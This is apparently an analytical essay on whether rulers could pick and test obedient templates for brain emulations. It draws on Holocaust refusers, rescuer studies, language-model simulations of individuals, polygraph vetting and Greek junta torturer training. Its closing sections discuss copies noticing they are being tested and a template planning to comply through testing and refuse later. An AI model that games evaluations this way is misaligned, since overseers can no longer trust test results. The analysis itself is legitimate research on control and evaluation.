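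One officer, Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, had refused the night before. He said that as a reserve officer and a Hamburg businessman he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children. He later explained that he had a thriving firm at home and did not need a police career. Historians noticed his independence because he had refused, and they have no list of the independent men who shot, so his case gives little reason to look for people who depend on the state for their living.

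Browning thinks most of the killers acted from deference to authority, concern for their careers and, above all, reluctance to leave the killing to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because German antisemitism had led them to believe it was right. He dismissed much of their professed reluctance as self-serving, which is reasonable, since they were talking to prosecutors. Browning replied that some of the policemen came from Luxembourg and seem to have behaved like the Germans, although the evidence about them is thin.

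The New York Review of Books notes that no serious scholar denies that ordinary German men became mass killers. The dispute is about their motives, which matter for predicting who will refuse. If Goldhagen was right, a forecaster should ask what a man thinks of the victims, and if Browning was right, how he behaves in front of his comrades. On Goldhagen's account, the killings are also weaker evidence about obedience, because men who believed in the massacres would hardly have needed orders.

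Officers of the same rank could respond differently to the same order. On about 7 October 1941, a German battalion commander told his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* reports that one complied immediately and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry it out and retreated to his office. A test that measured only whether he would shoot anyone himself might have classed him as a refuser, although the civilians in his area were still killed.

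The best evidence about refusers comes from German war-crimes investigations. *Those Who Said "No!"* (Kitterman, 1988) documented 85 cases in which one or more people refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners of war. None of them was killed for refusing, and very few suffered any other serious consequence, although German soldiers widely believed that refusing an order would endanger their lives. Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* later reported that Kitterman had found 135 cases, also with no deaths.

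In 41 of the 85 cases, the records give no reason for the refusal. Of the other 44, 23 involved moral, religious or humanitarian reasons. Fifteen refusers thought the killings illegal, seven said that shooting people wasn't their job, seven feared emotional disturbance, and two thought the executions politically unwise (some gave more than one reason). So even a perfect test of conscience might have missed nearly half of the people whose reasons we know. Some of the others may have had moral objections but given a safer reason, since it was easier to tell an SS officer that the killing wasn't their unit's job than to call it murder.

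A quick look at the records of some men who refused could have misled a selector. Albert Battel, a lawyer and army officer, had been a member of the Nazi Party since 1933. In July 1942 he and his commander closed the bridges at Przemyśl to the SS, and Battel forced his way into the ghetto and took 80 to 100 Jews to the army's headquarters. There had been warning signs, since a party court had reprimanded him for lending money to a Jewish colleague, and other judicial investigations also indicated that he had been willing to help Jews before the war. Friedrich Dern commanded a battalion of the Waffen-SS, which should have been well selected. When he learned that one of his companies had shot Jews and Poles, he wrote to Berlin that his battalion would never do it again. His superiors broke up the battalion but later promoted him.

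Walter Entrich's refusal might have been the easiest to predict. He and his superior had often talked about the killings and had agreed to refuse any order to take part. When the SS asked Entrich in late 1943 whether he would kill several hundred Jews, he said no. No test could have anticipated why another man refused. One of the Jews lined up before him knew him and begged him to shoot straight, and he found that he couldn't shoot.

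We can't calculate a refusal rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many people received similar orders and obeyed. Kitterman also worked from cases that witnesses and documents could confirm, and someone who quietly reported sick may have left no evidence. The cases do show that punishment can depend on how a person refuses. Nikolaus Hornig, who refused to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners, spent years in Buchenwald concentration camp but kept his officer's rank and pay. The court punished him mainly because he had told his men that the law allowed them to refuse.

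### Rescuers and the problem of hindsight

Psychologists have tried to find out what set apart the people who hid Jews or helped them escape. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner reported that rescuers more often remembered parents who reasoned with them instead of hitting them, and who applied moral rules to outsiders as well as to their own group. In an interview for *Research Indicates Real Heroes Come from Loving Families* (Elias, 2001), Samuel Oliner claimed that future heroes had a definite profile. The couple had by then studied 800 rescuers and 250 bystanders.

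Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005) tested such a profile statistically in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*. They gave 80 rescuers, 73 bystanders and 43 people who had left Europe before the war questionnaires on empathy, social responsibility, risk-taking, autonomy, authoritarianism and similar traits. A formula combining the scores put 80.2% of the people in the right group, compared with 41% if everyone had been assigned to the largest group. UMass Lowell's *Roots of Moral Courage* describes a 2007 follow-up with 79 rescuers and 73 non-rescuers, in which the formula classified 96.1% of them correctly.

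No questionnaire about obedience comes close to this result, but the researchers already knew who the rescuers were and measured people's traits some sixty years after the events. As with the French game show, the act may have shaped the answers, especially for people since called heroes. Bocchiaro and colleagues warn that accounts collected long after an act can become explanations made up to fit it. The formula would probably also do worse on new people, like the weights fitted to the French players.

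Rescuers were also extremely rare. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* describes thousands of rescuers in a population of 700 million, whereas half of the people in the 2007 study were rescuers. If there had been 70,000 rescuers, or one person in 10,000, a test that correctly classified 96.1% of rescuers and 96.1% of non-rescuers would identify 96 of the 100 rescuers in a typical million people. It would also misidentify about 39,000 others as rescuers, so only about one in 400 of the people it identified would be a rescuer.

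This test would be hopeless for finding rescuers, but controllers want to avoid them and are willing to reject 39,000 harmless people to do so. Only about four of the remaining 961,000 people would be rescuers, or one in 250,000. The test could therefore be very good at excluding rescuers, if it were still as accurate when researchers used it before anyone had acted.

A prediction based on studies of rescuers probably wouldn't hold up, partly because people often needed an opportunity to become rescuers. Yad Vashem's *The Face of the Other* points out that most rescuers didn't go looking for people to save. Some bystanders might have helped if a desperate family had knocked on their door, so the researchers may have been comparing people who were asked for help with people who weren't. Rescuing also isn't quite the same as refusing, since someone who would take in a frightened child might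 still carry out an order to draw up a list of names.

A proper forecast would require researchers to record each person's personality scores and predict whether they will refuse, then give everyone the same order and compare the predictions with what people did. Neither the French nor the Amsterdam researchers did this, because they measured personality afterwards.

### Can a language model predict what a person will do?

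Language models make it easier to attempt forecasts of this kind. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then took surveys and played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, a person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. The participants repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, which shows how well their first responses predicted their second.

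| Prediction based on | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own response two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews and surveys clearly helped the model predict opinions, but in the games it did no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. It tended to play too rationally, keeping more for itself than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview can reveal a person's values without showing how she acts on them when money or reputation is involved. Three of them co-founded a company that develops such simulations, so they had no obvious motive to understate the model's abilities.

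The first version of their study became known for an accuracy of 85%, meaning that it predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced them themselves. The new version scores 92% by the same measure, but always giving the most common answer scores 75%. Correlations can mislead in a similar way. A model given only a person's age, politics and so on predicted the Big Five personality traits with a correlation of 0.73, but its average error was no smaller than if it had given everyone the average score. The correlation can be high because most people have a similar profile, for example more agreeable than neurotic, so it doesn't show that the model can identify which people are more agreeable than others, as a selector would need.

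*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested models of individuals built from their answers to more than 500 questions. It compared the models with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation across people between the models' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models given just 14 facts such as age, income and party. The two kinds of model did not reliably differ in the accuracy of individual answers. Many of the outcomes were attitudes or intentions, so predicting difficult acts may be harder still.

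Controllers want somebody at the extreme end of the scale, where these models seem especially unreliable. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the models' answers varied less than people's did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also reports that many models stay close to what they would predict for people in general, and warns that a low average error can hide this. A model that predicts that everybody is slightly more ordinary than they are could be right about most candidates but wrong about the one the controllers want.

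Even a model that reproduced someone's statements perfectly might fail to predict her refusal. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, found no comparisons of simulated and real behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games. They cite evidence that simulated people almost always act on their beliefs, while real people do so much less consistently. A model faithful to what the Amsterdam forecasters said would therefore have predicted 96% defiance. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) traces the problem to the training text, which contains what people wrote but no direct record of what they did. It recommends asking a simulated person what she has just done instead of what she will do, because people describe their past acts more reliably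 than their future ones.

Predictions for groups look better. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and laboratory results, and lists Milgram's experiment among those that models have replicated. But the models were presumably trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment, so they may be reproducing his results rather than predicting them. Asking a model to describe the distribution of responses may also be more accurate than having it play the individuals one by one, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports for most general-purpose models.

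Researchers have also put models with assigned personalities through Milgram's procedure (*Assessing Social Alignment*, 2024). These personalities don't belong to particular people, so the predictions can't be checked against anyone's actual obedience. Park and colleagues mention a more promising idea, which is to add records of what people do. They cite work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from their everyday computer use. A state that watches its citizens closely would have plenty of such records, but very few would show anyone receiving an order to kill.

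### What a forecast would have to achieve

A general with 100,000 human soldiers mainly needs to know how many will refuse. If he expects 10% to refuse, he can send extra men, and it hardly matters which ones refuse. Past experiments give him a starting estimate, and a language model may help him adjust it. An official choosing between two candidates needs to know which is less likely to refuse, even if he can't estimate the refusal rate accurately. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between predicted and actual refusal makes him right somewhat more often than a coin toss, and that small advantage adds up if he fills thousands of posts.

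Controllers who want a single template need much more than this. A ranking shows who is most likely to obey but not how likely they are to do so, so even the top candidate might refuse. Even a very low risk of refusal adds up over many orders. Someone with an independent 1% chance of refusing each terrible order has only a 37% chance of carrying out a hundred of them. The real chances wouldn't be independent, and the risk might be concentrated in one kind of order that the person had never received, such as an order to shoot someone they knew.

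It would also be difficult to check a forecast of 99% obedience. One act of obedience would be little help, because it is almost as likely if the true figure is 95%. To distinguish the two with reasonable confidence, the controllers would have to give about a hundred people with the same forecast an equally terrible order and count the refusals. No state is known to have done this, although armies and secret services have long had to decide whom to trust.

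## How well does loyalty vetting work in armies, police and secret services?

States have no proven test of obedience, so before they trust people with weapons, prisons or secret files, they vet them by searching their past and present lives for signs that they might betray their employer. Most vetting is a search for reasons to reject someone, and it rarely produces direct evidence that she would carry out an order she hated.

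### What each check is for

The US Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) lists warning signs in people who work with nuclear weapons. Someone deep in debt may break the law to get money, and unexplained wealth may be a sign that someone already has. A person with a secret that would ruin her reputation could be blackmailed. Heavy drinking, a criminal record or a habit of breaking rules raises doubts about a person's judgement. Investigators check police, credit and employment records for these signs. They also talk to former bosses, neighbours and friends, who may mention things that the candidate left out. In the nuclear programme, medical staff also read the candidate's health records, and the official who must vouch for her interviews her in person.

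Nuclear staff continue to face checks after they get the job. They take drug tests, undergo a new investigation every five years and must report anything that might make them or their colleagues unreliable. Those in certain command and control posts can also face random polygraph tests.

Family and political history matter in vetting because a foreign government may be able to threaten or reward a candidate's relatives, and because selectors often assume that children share their parents' politics. Such information can be very old. After the Greek army seized power in April 1967, it sent thousands of people, some of them elderly, to island camps on the basis of files from the civil war twenty years earlier. According to Amnesty International's *The First Torturers' Trial 1975* (1977), many stayed there only because they refused to sign a "Declaration of Loyalty" renouncing the Communist Party.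 The declaration was nearly worthless as a test of loyalty, because a communist who was willing to lie could sign it and go home. It was better at identifying people with a conscience, who stayed in the camps because they wouldn't sign a statement they despised.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the answers are true. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and worked through an example of an organisation with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. Roughly, this means that if an examiner tested a randomly chosen spy and a randomly chosen loyal employee, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten.

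The examiners still have to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. The table gives the Council's figures for two possible cutoffs and the probabilities those figures imply.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
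| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the first setting, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. With the second, it clears most of its staff but misses eight of the ten spies. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, which is still less than the 99.9% the agency would get right by declaring everybody loyal.

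The Council thought that real screening would do worse than this. All 57 of the studies it used to estimate accuracy dealt with specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the guilty person knew exactly what he was lying about. An employee asked whether she has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person may not be sure of the true answer. The Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for the Department of Energy to rely on in screening its staff, though the test might still frighten people into behaving or confessing. The department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

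An agency with thousands of posts to fill must either investigate the 1,598 loyal people who fail, do without them, or employ them under suspicion. As with the test for rescuers, a controller who wants one template can reject everyone who fails, which cuts his chance of picking a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. If he considered only the 10% of candidates who looked most truthful, his chance would fall to about one in 100,000, assuming the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of the same width.

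That last figure assumes that spies don't train for the test. The Council found that some physical or mental countermeasures can apparently help liars pass laboratory tests, though nobody knows how well they work against an examiner who is looking for them. Suppose one of the ten spies has learned to produce a perfectly calm chart. He will be among the 1,000 people who look most truthful, so the chance of picking a spy from that group rises back to one in 1,000, the same as with no test.

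Even a perfect lie detector, which would expose anyone hiding a fact, could miss an officer who would refuse to fire on a crowd. She may sincerely expect to follow every order because she has never imagined being given that order. Judging by Milgram's experiments, such people are much more common than spies. If one candidate in a thousand is a spy, removing the spies hardly changes the odds that the person chosen will obey.

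### People who change after they are cleared

Vetting can also clear someone who is loyal at the time but turns disloyal years later. The US Navy trusted John Walker with its codes, and he betrayed it for some twenty years before his arrest in 1985. That year the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage, a record. Many of the people caught by then held high-level clearances, according to *Espionage*, a government article on why people spy. Politicians began to question the value of the clearances, and the Defense Department responded by setting up a research centre, now known as PERSEREC, to study the cases.

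*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), PERSEREC's main study, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences in that period, up from 150 in an earlier PERSEREC study. Very few of them seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. An exception was Ana Montes, who had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. A good polygraph test when she was hired might have caught her, but the same test could not have caught Walker, who hadn't yet done anything when he joined.

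About three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over some twenty years either volunteered or were recruited by a close American friend who had volunteered, according to Richards Heuer, who wrote for the Defense Department's security research centre. Foreign services rarely made the first move, because they can't easily tell which cleared employees would be willing to sell secrets. They seem to be no better at identifying disloyal people than controllers are at identifying loyal ones.

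The case summaries in PERSEREC's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security* (2009) are meant to show employees that spies are real people in workplaces like their own. They are useful for training, but they are a poor basis for predicting who will spy. A file on 209 spies doesn't include the employees who had the same debts, grudges or failing marriages and stayed loyal, or the spies who were never caught. Continued monitoring should help with people who change, but it isn't reliable either. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling the CIA's secrets to Moscow.

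Controllers could avoid much of this trouble with emulations by repeatedly returning them to a saved state, as Shulman proposed, so that the copies have no time to run up debts or grow bitter about a missed promotion. But resetting them also preserves their loyalty to particular people, which is dangerous when the people giving the orders change. A copy saved while devoted to one president would still be devoted to him after his successor took office.

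### Who may turn the key?

The nuclear manual belongs to the Personnel Reliability Program, one of the few kinds of vetting that come close to testing obedience itself. The people in it must never use a weapon without an order and must always use it when a valid order comes, so someone too ready to act is as dangerous as someone who hesitates. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) lists the official criteria, including mental alertness, emotional stability, personal integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A certifying official who loses confidence in someone's reliability can remove her on that ground alone.

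During Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering lost the Air Force's confidence by asking in missile training how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane president. He had flown rescue helicopters under fire in Vietnam and was expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. According to Ron Rosenbaum's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011), the Air Force pulled him out of the class and told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, and he became a lorry driver.

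Hering said that his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, so he needed a way to recognise one. He hadn't refused to launch anything. Others worried about the president too. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received an unusual order from Nixon should check with him first. Decades later Hering told Rosenbaum that he would ask his question again, but that perhaps he hadn't been "a good match" for the job.

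The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting officers who didn't question launch orders. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that an attack will bring retaliation, and an enemy who thought launch crews would debate the order might risk an attack. A crew underground also cannot judge whether the president has acted wisely. The U.S. Claims Court (1989) accepted this reasoning in the case of another officer, Captain Larry Tilley, and wrote that a missile silo had no room for people who would launch only in retaliation, for example, or only against military targets.

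The court nevertheless ruled for Tilley, whose case is in some ways more instructive than Hering's. He had spent four years on a Titan missile crew as an enlisted man and had an outstanding record as an officer when the Air Force drafted him into missile work in 1980. At the start of his training he said he morally objected to using nuclear weapons offensively. A few days later, after learning at a briefing that an unprovoked first strike was against American policy, he told a superior that he could turn the key if given a valid order. The Air Force suspended his training anyway, took away his certification and discharged him, citing among other things a "defective attitude".

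The service's own rules required trainees to report any doubts and forbade punishing them for losing their certification. The Department of Defense (1993) later repeated that losing certification is not a punishment and does not necessarily make someone unsuitable for other work. A military review board recommended that Tilley get his job back, but an assistant secretary of the Air Force overruled it. He noted that the service had dismissed 49 missile officers on moral grounds between fiscal 1979 and 1985, about seven a year. The court called Tilley's discharge arbitrary and pointed out that officers will stop admitting moral doubts if doing so ends their careers.

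Trying to select against conscience by asking about it removes only the people who admit to doubts. A witness for Tilley testified that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training. Suppose that 20 of 100 trainees have serious doubts and five say so. Removing those five leaves 15 doubters among 95 people, so their share falls only from 20% to about 16%. If word gets round and only one of 20 doubters speaks up in the next class of 100, the share falls only to about 19%, and the programme would mostly be selecting people who keep their doubts to themselves.

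The programme's record shows very little about whether any of them would refuse, because no American missile crew has ever received a genuine order to launch in a war. Crews drill constantly, and the court noted that only the codes distinguish a drill from a real launch, but an officer who turns the key in an exercise hasn't agreed to kill millions of people. Tilley's four years on a Titan crew don't show what he would have done if ordered to launch, either.

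Some in the Air Force reject the idea that the programme produces people who will do anything. Air University's *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* calls it an affront to service members to suggest that they would stand by during an illegal attack for fear of losing their jobs, and argues that a president could not physically carry one out if his advisers opposed him. That may be true of generals with time to consult lawyers, but a young officer with a valid code and a few minutes has much less to go on. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook*, written for service members who doubt an order, explains that they can be punished for disobeying a lawful order and also for obeying an unlawful one. A controller who wanted blind obedience would presumably abolish the punishment for obeying unlawful orders.

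### How the Greek junta made torturers

The Greek dictatorship of 1967–74 is better evidence of how people selected and trained for obedience respond to terrible orders. Its military police, the ESA, tortured suspected opponents, and by the early 1970s conscripts were doing much of the torturing. In 1975 a court martial tried 14 officers and 18 soldiers. *The Education of a Torturer*, by the psychologists Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros, examines the testimony of 21 former soldiers, 16 of whom Haritos-Fatouros interviewed at length.

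The army first looked for physically strong recruits from anticommunist families, which excluded people likely to sympathise with the prisoners. Amnesty International describes three stages of selection: for the ESA training centre, then for the interrogation unit in Athens, and finally for work as a jailer or in the section that dealt with political prisoners. By the later stages, the officers had watched the men for some time. Michail Petrou, a jailer who pleaded guilty, said the officers wanted men who kept their mouths shut, were aggressive, intelligent and strong, and would inform on their comrades and follow orders blindly.

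From the start of training, senior soldiers beat the recruits in the lorries, in the lecture halls and during lessons, and made them eat the straps of their berets. Recruits swore on their knees to obey the commander-in-chief and the "revolution". Lecturers taught them that prisoners were worms to be crushed. In private slang, a group beating with fists was a "tea party", and one with clubs was a "tea party with toast".

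The officers then introduced torture in steps. A new man carried food to the cells, stood guard while veterans tortured someone, and was occasionally ordered to hit a prisoner. He then joined in group beatings, and later had to use other methods. The final appointment as a chief torturer came suddenly, so he had no time to think about it. As in Milgram's laboratory, each step was only a little worse than the last. Compliant men could wear civilian clothes, drive police cars, eat free in restaurants and count on a public job afterwards. A man who helped a prisoner could expect to take the prisoner's place.

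Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros found no record of delinquency or disturbed behaviour among the soldiers before their service, and all were leading normal lives when interviewed. Haritos-Fatouros later wrote a book concluding, in its publisher's words, that the torturer is "not born, but made". In Daly's newspaper profile, *The ordinary people who are capable of evil*, Haritos-Fatouros goes further and suggests that any of us might torture a stranger if told to.

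Her evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. These men did not need to be sadists, and without the training most would probably never have tortured anybody. But she studied men who had passed the selection. To learn whether the training would work on anyone, researchers would have to know how many men the officers rejected at each stage and what became of them. ESA's files burned when the regime fell. Amnesty International estimates that as many as 4,000 conscripts may have served in the interrogation unit over the seven years, but there is no count of the men the officers rejected.

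Nobody can say what percentage of the torturers' obedience came from selection and what percentage from training. The first screening was crude. It looked for strong men from anticommunist families, and very many young Greeks must have fit that description, so it can't account for most of their obedience. The later choices, which officers based on months of watching men under pressure, may have mattered a good deal more. They are hard to separate from the training, since a man who hit a prisoner when told to was both passing a test and learning to be a torturer.

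Some men who passed three rounds of selection still resisted. One soldier, Dionysios Charalambopoulos, testified that he was severely beaten and then transferred for helping a prisoner. Another said he had also helped prisoners but was only threatened. A third claimed he had shot himself with his service pistol to try to get away. The defendants had an obvious motive for stressing how dangerous refusal was, though the military code did punish disobedience with death. But Major Ilias Menenakos, whom the regime had arrested for not carrying out an order to attack students, told the court that a soldier who refused would only be transferred. Both accounts could be true of different officers and different years.

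The training also produced cruelty that no one had ordered. Former prisoners described drunken guards touring the cells at night and discussing whom to beat. One prisoner said that even the worst torturer showed some human instincts when alone but became a wild beast among his comrades. This should discourage controllers who want only obedience, because the group pressure that made the men follow orders also drove them to go further than they were told.

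The graduates were loyal to a surprisingly small circle. Some swore a special oath to their own commanding officer, which Amnesty International thinks no ordinary military dictator would willingly allow. Torturers told one royalist prisoner that he would die for insulting "our father", meaning Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of ESA. In November 1973 Ioannidis overthrew the dictator, Georgios Papadopoulos, whose bodyguards had come from ESA.

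The Greek case suggests that an ordinary, fairly sympathetic candidate might be enough as a template if the training is harsh and gradual. Controllers would need to train only one emulation, but they would still have to supply the comrades, the fear and the rewards. They could also end up with a torturer who obeys one officer and enjoys the work.

### Political loyalty tests in 2025 and 2026

Governments still try to screen for political loyalty, sometimes by asking applicants directly. In May 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, introduced a hiring plan with four short essay questions for most civil service applicants. One asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to name one or two that mattered to them. The office presented the plan as a way to hire capable people committed to serving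 the country. It has denied that the question is a loyalty test and said applicants may leave it blank. Federal employees' unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question pressures people to praise the president and violates their freedom of speech.

As a measure of future obedience, an essay like this has the same fault as the Greek declaration. An opponent of the president who badly wants the job can write 200 enthusiastic words, while an honest supporter who thinks civil servants should be neutral may write nothing. Applicants must certify that they wrote their answers without help from a chatbot, but dishonest applicants can use one and certify falsely.

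The FBI has reportedly used the polygraph for a similar purpose. In the spring of 2025 it confirmed that it was testing employees to find the source of leaks, which is a conventional use. In July the New York Times reported that examiners had also asked some senior staff whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. The bureau declined to comment, and former agents objected that its employees owe their loyalty to the constitution. The test may work somewhat better here than in the Council's example, because a question about something a person has said is clearer than most screening questions. But criticising one's boss is very common and is weak evidence that someone would refuse an order.

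The Chinese Communist Party controls promotions in the armed forces, places political officers throughout the ranks and demands absolute loyalty to the party and its leader, Xi Jinping. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the military. In January 2026 it said that the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff were under investigation. Zhang had known Xi for decades, and their fathers had fought together in the civil war.

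According to the official account, the officers in the October cases had committed serious crimes involving very large sums of money. The army's newspaper later accused Zhang of undermining Xi's authority over the military. The men have had no chance to reply in public. Foreign analysts disagree about whether Xi was fighting corruption, breaking up rival networks or removing anyone strong enough to threaten him. If the charges are true, decades of political vetting promoted disloyal men to the top, but if they are false, the vetting may have worked and Xi may have removed loyal officers because he distrusted its results.

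One of the nine, Miao Hua, had run the department that handled political education and vetted officers for promotion. Whether or not Miao did so, someone in that position can fill an army with people who owe their careers to him. If the army were made up of copies of one person, the official who picked the template would need to place only one such person.

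## What could be learned from the scan and from testing copies?

Controllers who don't trust the official who picked the template could check his choice by running copies of it. They could test it more thoroughly than any army has been able to test its soldiers, because a copy started from a saved state knows nothing of what happened to the other copies. A recruit who goes through a staged mutiny remembers it, talks about it and may act differently the next time. With copies, controllers can put the same mind into the same situation a thousand times, or change one detail and see what difference it makes. For example, Milgram could never learn whether someone who obeyed alone would also have obeyed beside two people who refused, but controllers could add such people one at a time until the template refused too.

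By testing copies, researchers would also be testing the emulations they meant to use. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to compare an emulation with the original. Researchers can check whether it predicts brain recordings that they held back when they built it, and whether it behaves like the original once it has a simulated or robotic body. If the scan loses some of a person's character, her record of obedience may no longer apply to the copies, but tests on the copies still do.

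Testing copies can help controllers choose between people they have already scanned, or between saved states of one person. But controllers still need the weaker methods of the earlier sections to decide whom to scan, because a person can't be copied before being scanned.

### Tests, threats and training

Shulman suggests controllers could combine exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. In a staged situation, a copy would receive an order it believed to be real, while the controllers recorded its behavior and the activity of its simulated neurons.

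He also describes how a firm could experiment with training by putting thousands or millions of copies of one person through different kinds of education, building the next generation from those that did best and deleting the rest. Shulman thinks the same methods could produce trusted motives. The Greek junta needed training that worked on many conscripts, but controllers who could copy people would need it to work only once. If harsh training turned one copy in a thousand into a willing torturer, that copy could become the template.

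Caplan proposed testing a few dozen copies and threatening the rest with pain if they did worse. He meant this to reveal ability. Used on obedience, it would show which threats work. But Peter McCluskey estimates that the top emulated managers would do something like millennia of work between human inspections, and no trial with a few dozen copies could cover that much work.

### Three hundred copies that all comply

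Suppose controllers stage a protest outside a ministry, in which an officer orders a copy to fire on the crowd. They run it with 300 copies, and all 300 fire. If the true refusal rate in that situation were 1%, the chance that all 300 would fire is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The controllers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of copies. It is about 8% if Caplan's few dozen means 36, and 0.1% with 3,000 copies.

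The runs have to differ for this to work. A program that always gives the same output for the same input would do the same thing 300 times, and the controllers would learn no more than from one run. They would need to vary the officer's voice, the weather, how tired the copy is and the random noise in its neurons. The 1% figure then applies to that range of conditions.

When controllers test many candidates, some can also pass by luck. If 60 saved states each refused 1% of the time, about three would get through 300 runs each without refusing. Controllers can catch this by testing fresh copies of the ones that passed, which takes little extra effort.

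A bigger limitation is that the 300 copies all faced one kind of order. Controllers could instead give each copy a different order. If those orders were a random sample of what copies would face in service, and all 300 copies obeyed, that would mean copies would refuse fewer than about 1% of real orders. But nobody can draw a random sample of future orders, and even a random sample could miss the ones that matter. If one order in 200 would make this template refuse, a sample of 300 would include no such order 22% of the time, and most copies that later received one would refuse. For example, the man in Kitterman's records who couldn't shoot someone who knew him might have passed any number of tests with strangers.

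An hour at a staged protest also doesn't show what a copy will do after six months of guarding real prisoners. Controllers could try simulating all six months, which would take less than two days at 100 times human speed. But they would have to supply half a year of convincing colleagues, prisoners and news, and real service would still include events they hadn't imagined.

A copy may also learn what its work is for. One that compiles addresses might obey every order until it learns that the police use its lists to make arrests at night. Controllers can include this discovery in a test, but they have to guess correctly how much the copy will find out and from whom. It might accept the arrests if an official explained them, but might not if it found its own brother on the list.

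### Would a copy know that it was a test?

A template who knows she is volunteering for such a programme will expect tests, and so will all her copies. How reasonable it is for a copy to suspect a test depends on what share of the copies given the same order are being tested. If controllers use 300 copies to test an order that 100,000 guards will later receive, only 0.3% of the copies that hear it will be in a test. If they rehearse a coup with 3,000 copies and then carry it out with 500, about 86% of the copies ordered to storm the parliament will be in a rehearsal, so a sensible copy should assume that the parliament is probably fake. Tests are therefore least convincing for the rare orders that rulers care about most.

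A copy that suspects its victims aren't real would probably look more obedient than it is, since shooting people who don't exist harms nobody. In most versions of Milgram's experiment, the people who doubted that the learner was in pain gave higher shocks on average. Knowing that one is in an experiment may also increase obedience. Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, report that nobody refused in the pilot studies for their brain-scanner experiment because the volunteers didn't dare disobey in a hospital. In the later paper on officer cadets, Tricoche and colleagues add that the volunteers had thought refusing would bias the study. These volunteers believed the shocks were real and obeyed partly because they were in a study, so convincing a copy that its victims are real would not solve the whole problem.

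Controllers have two fairly good replies, one of which is to stop pretending. Caspar designed the method in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* to avoid cover stories by using real shocks and explaining everything openly. Ruthless controllers could likewise order copies to hurt real prisoners or other emulations.

They could also make real service look like a test. American missile crews drill so often that only the codes distinguish an exercise from a launch. If copies can never tell whether an order is real, they should behave in service as they did in tests, however suspicious they are. This works well for someone who sits underground and turns a key, but it would be much harder to keep up for a police officer who spends months among real citizens.

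Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. An opponent of the regime could decide before her scan to obey every order for the first hundred days and then refuse to fire on crowds. Her copies would all remember the plan and could carry it out without communicating. If the tests lasted less than a hundred days, all 300 copies would comply.

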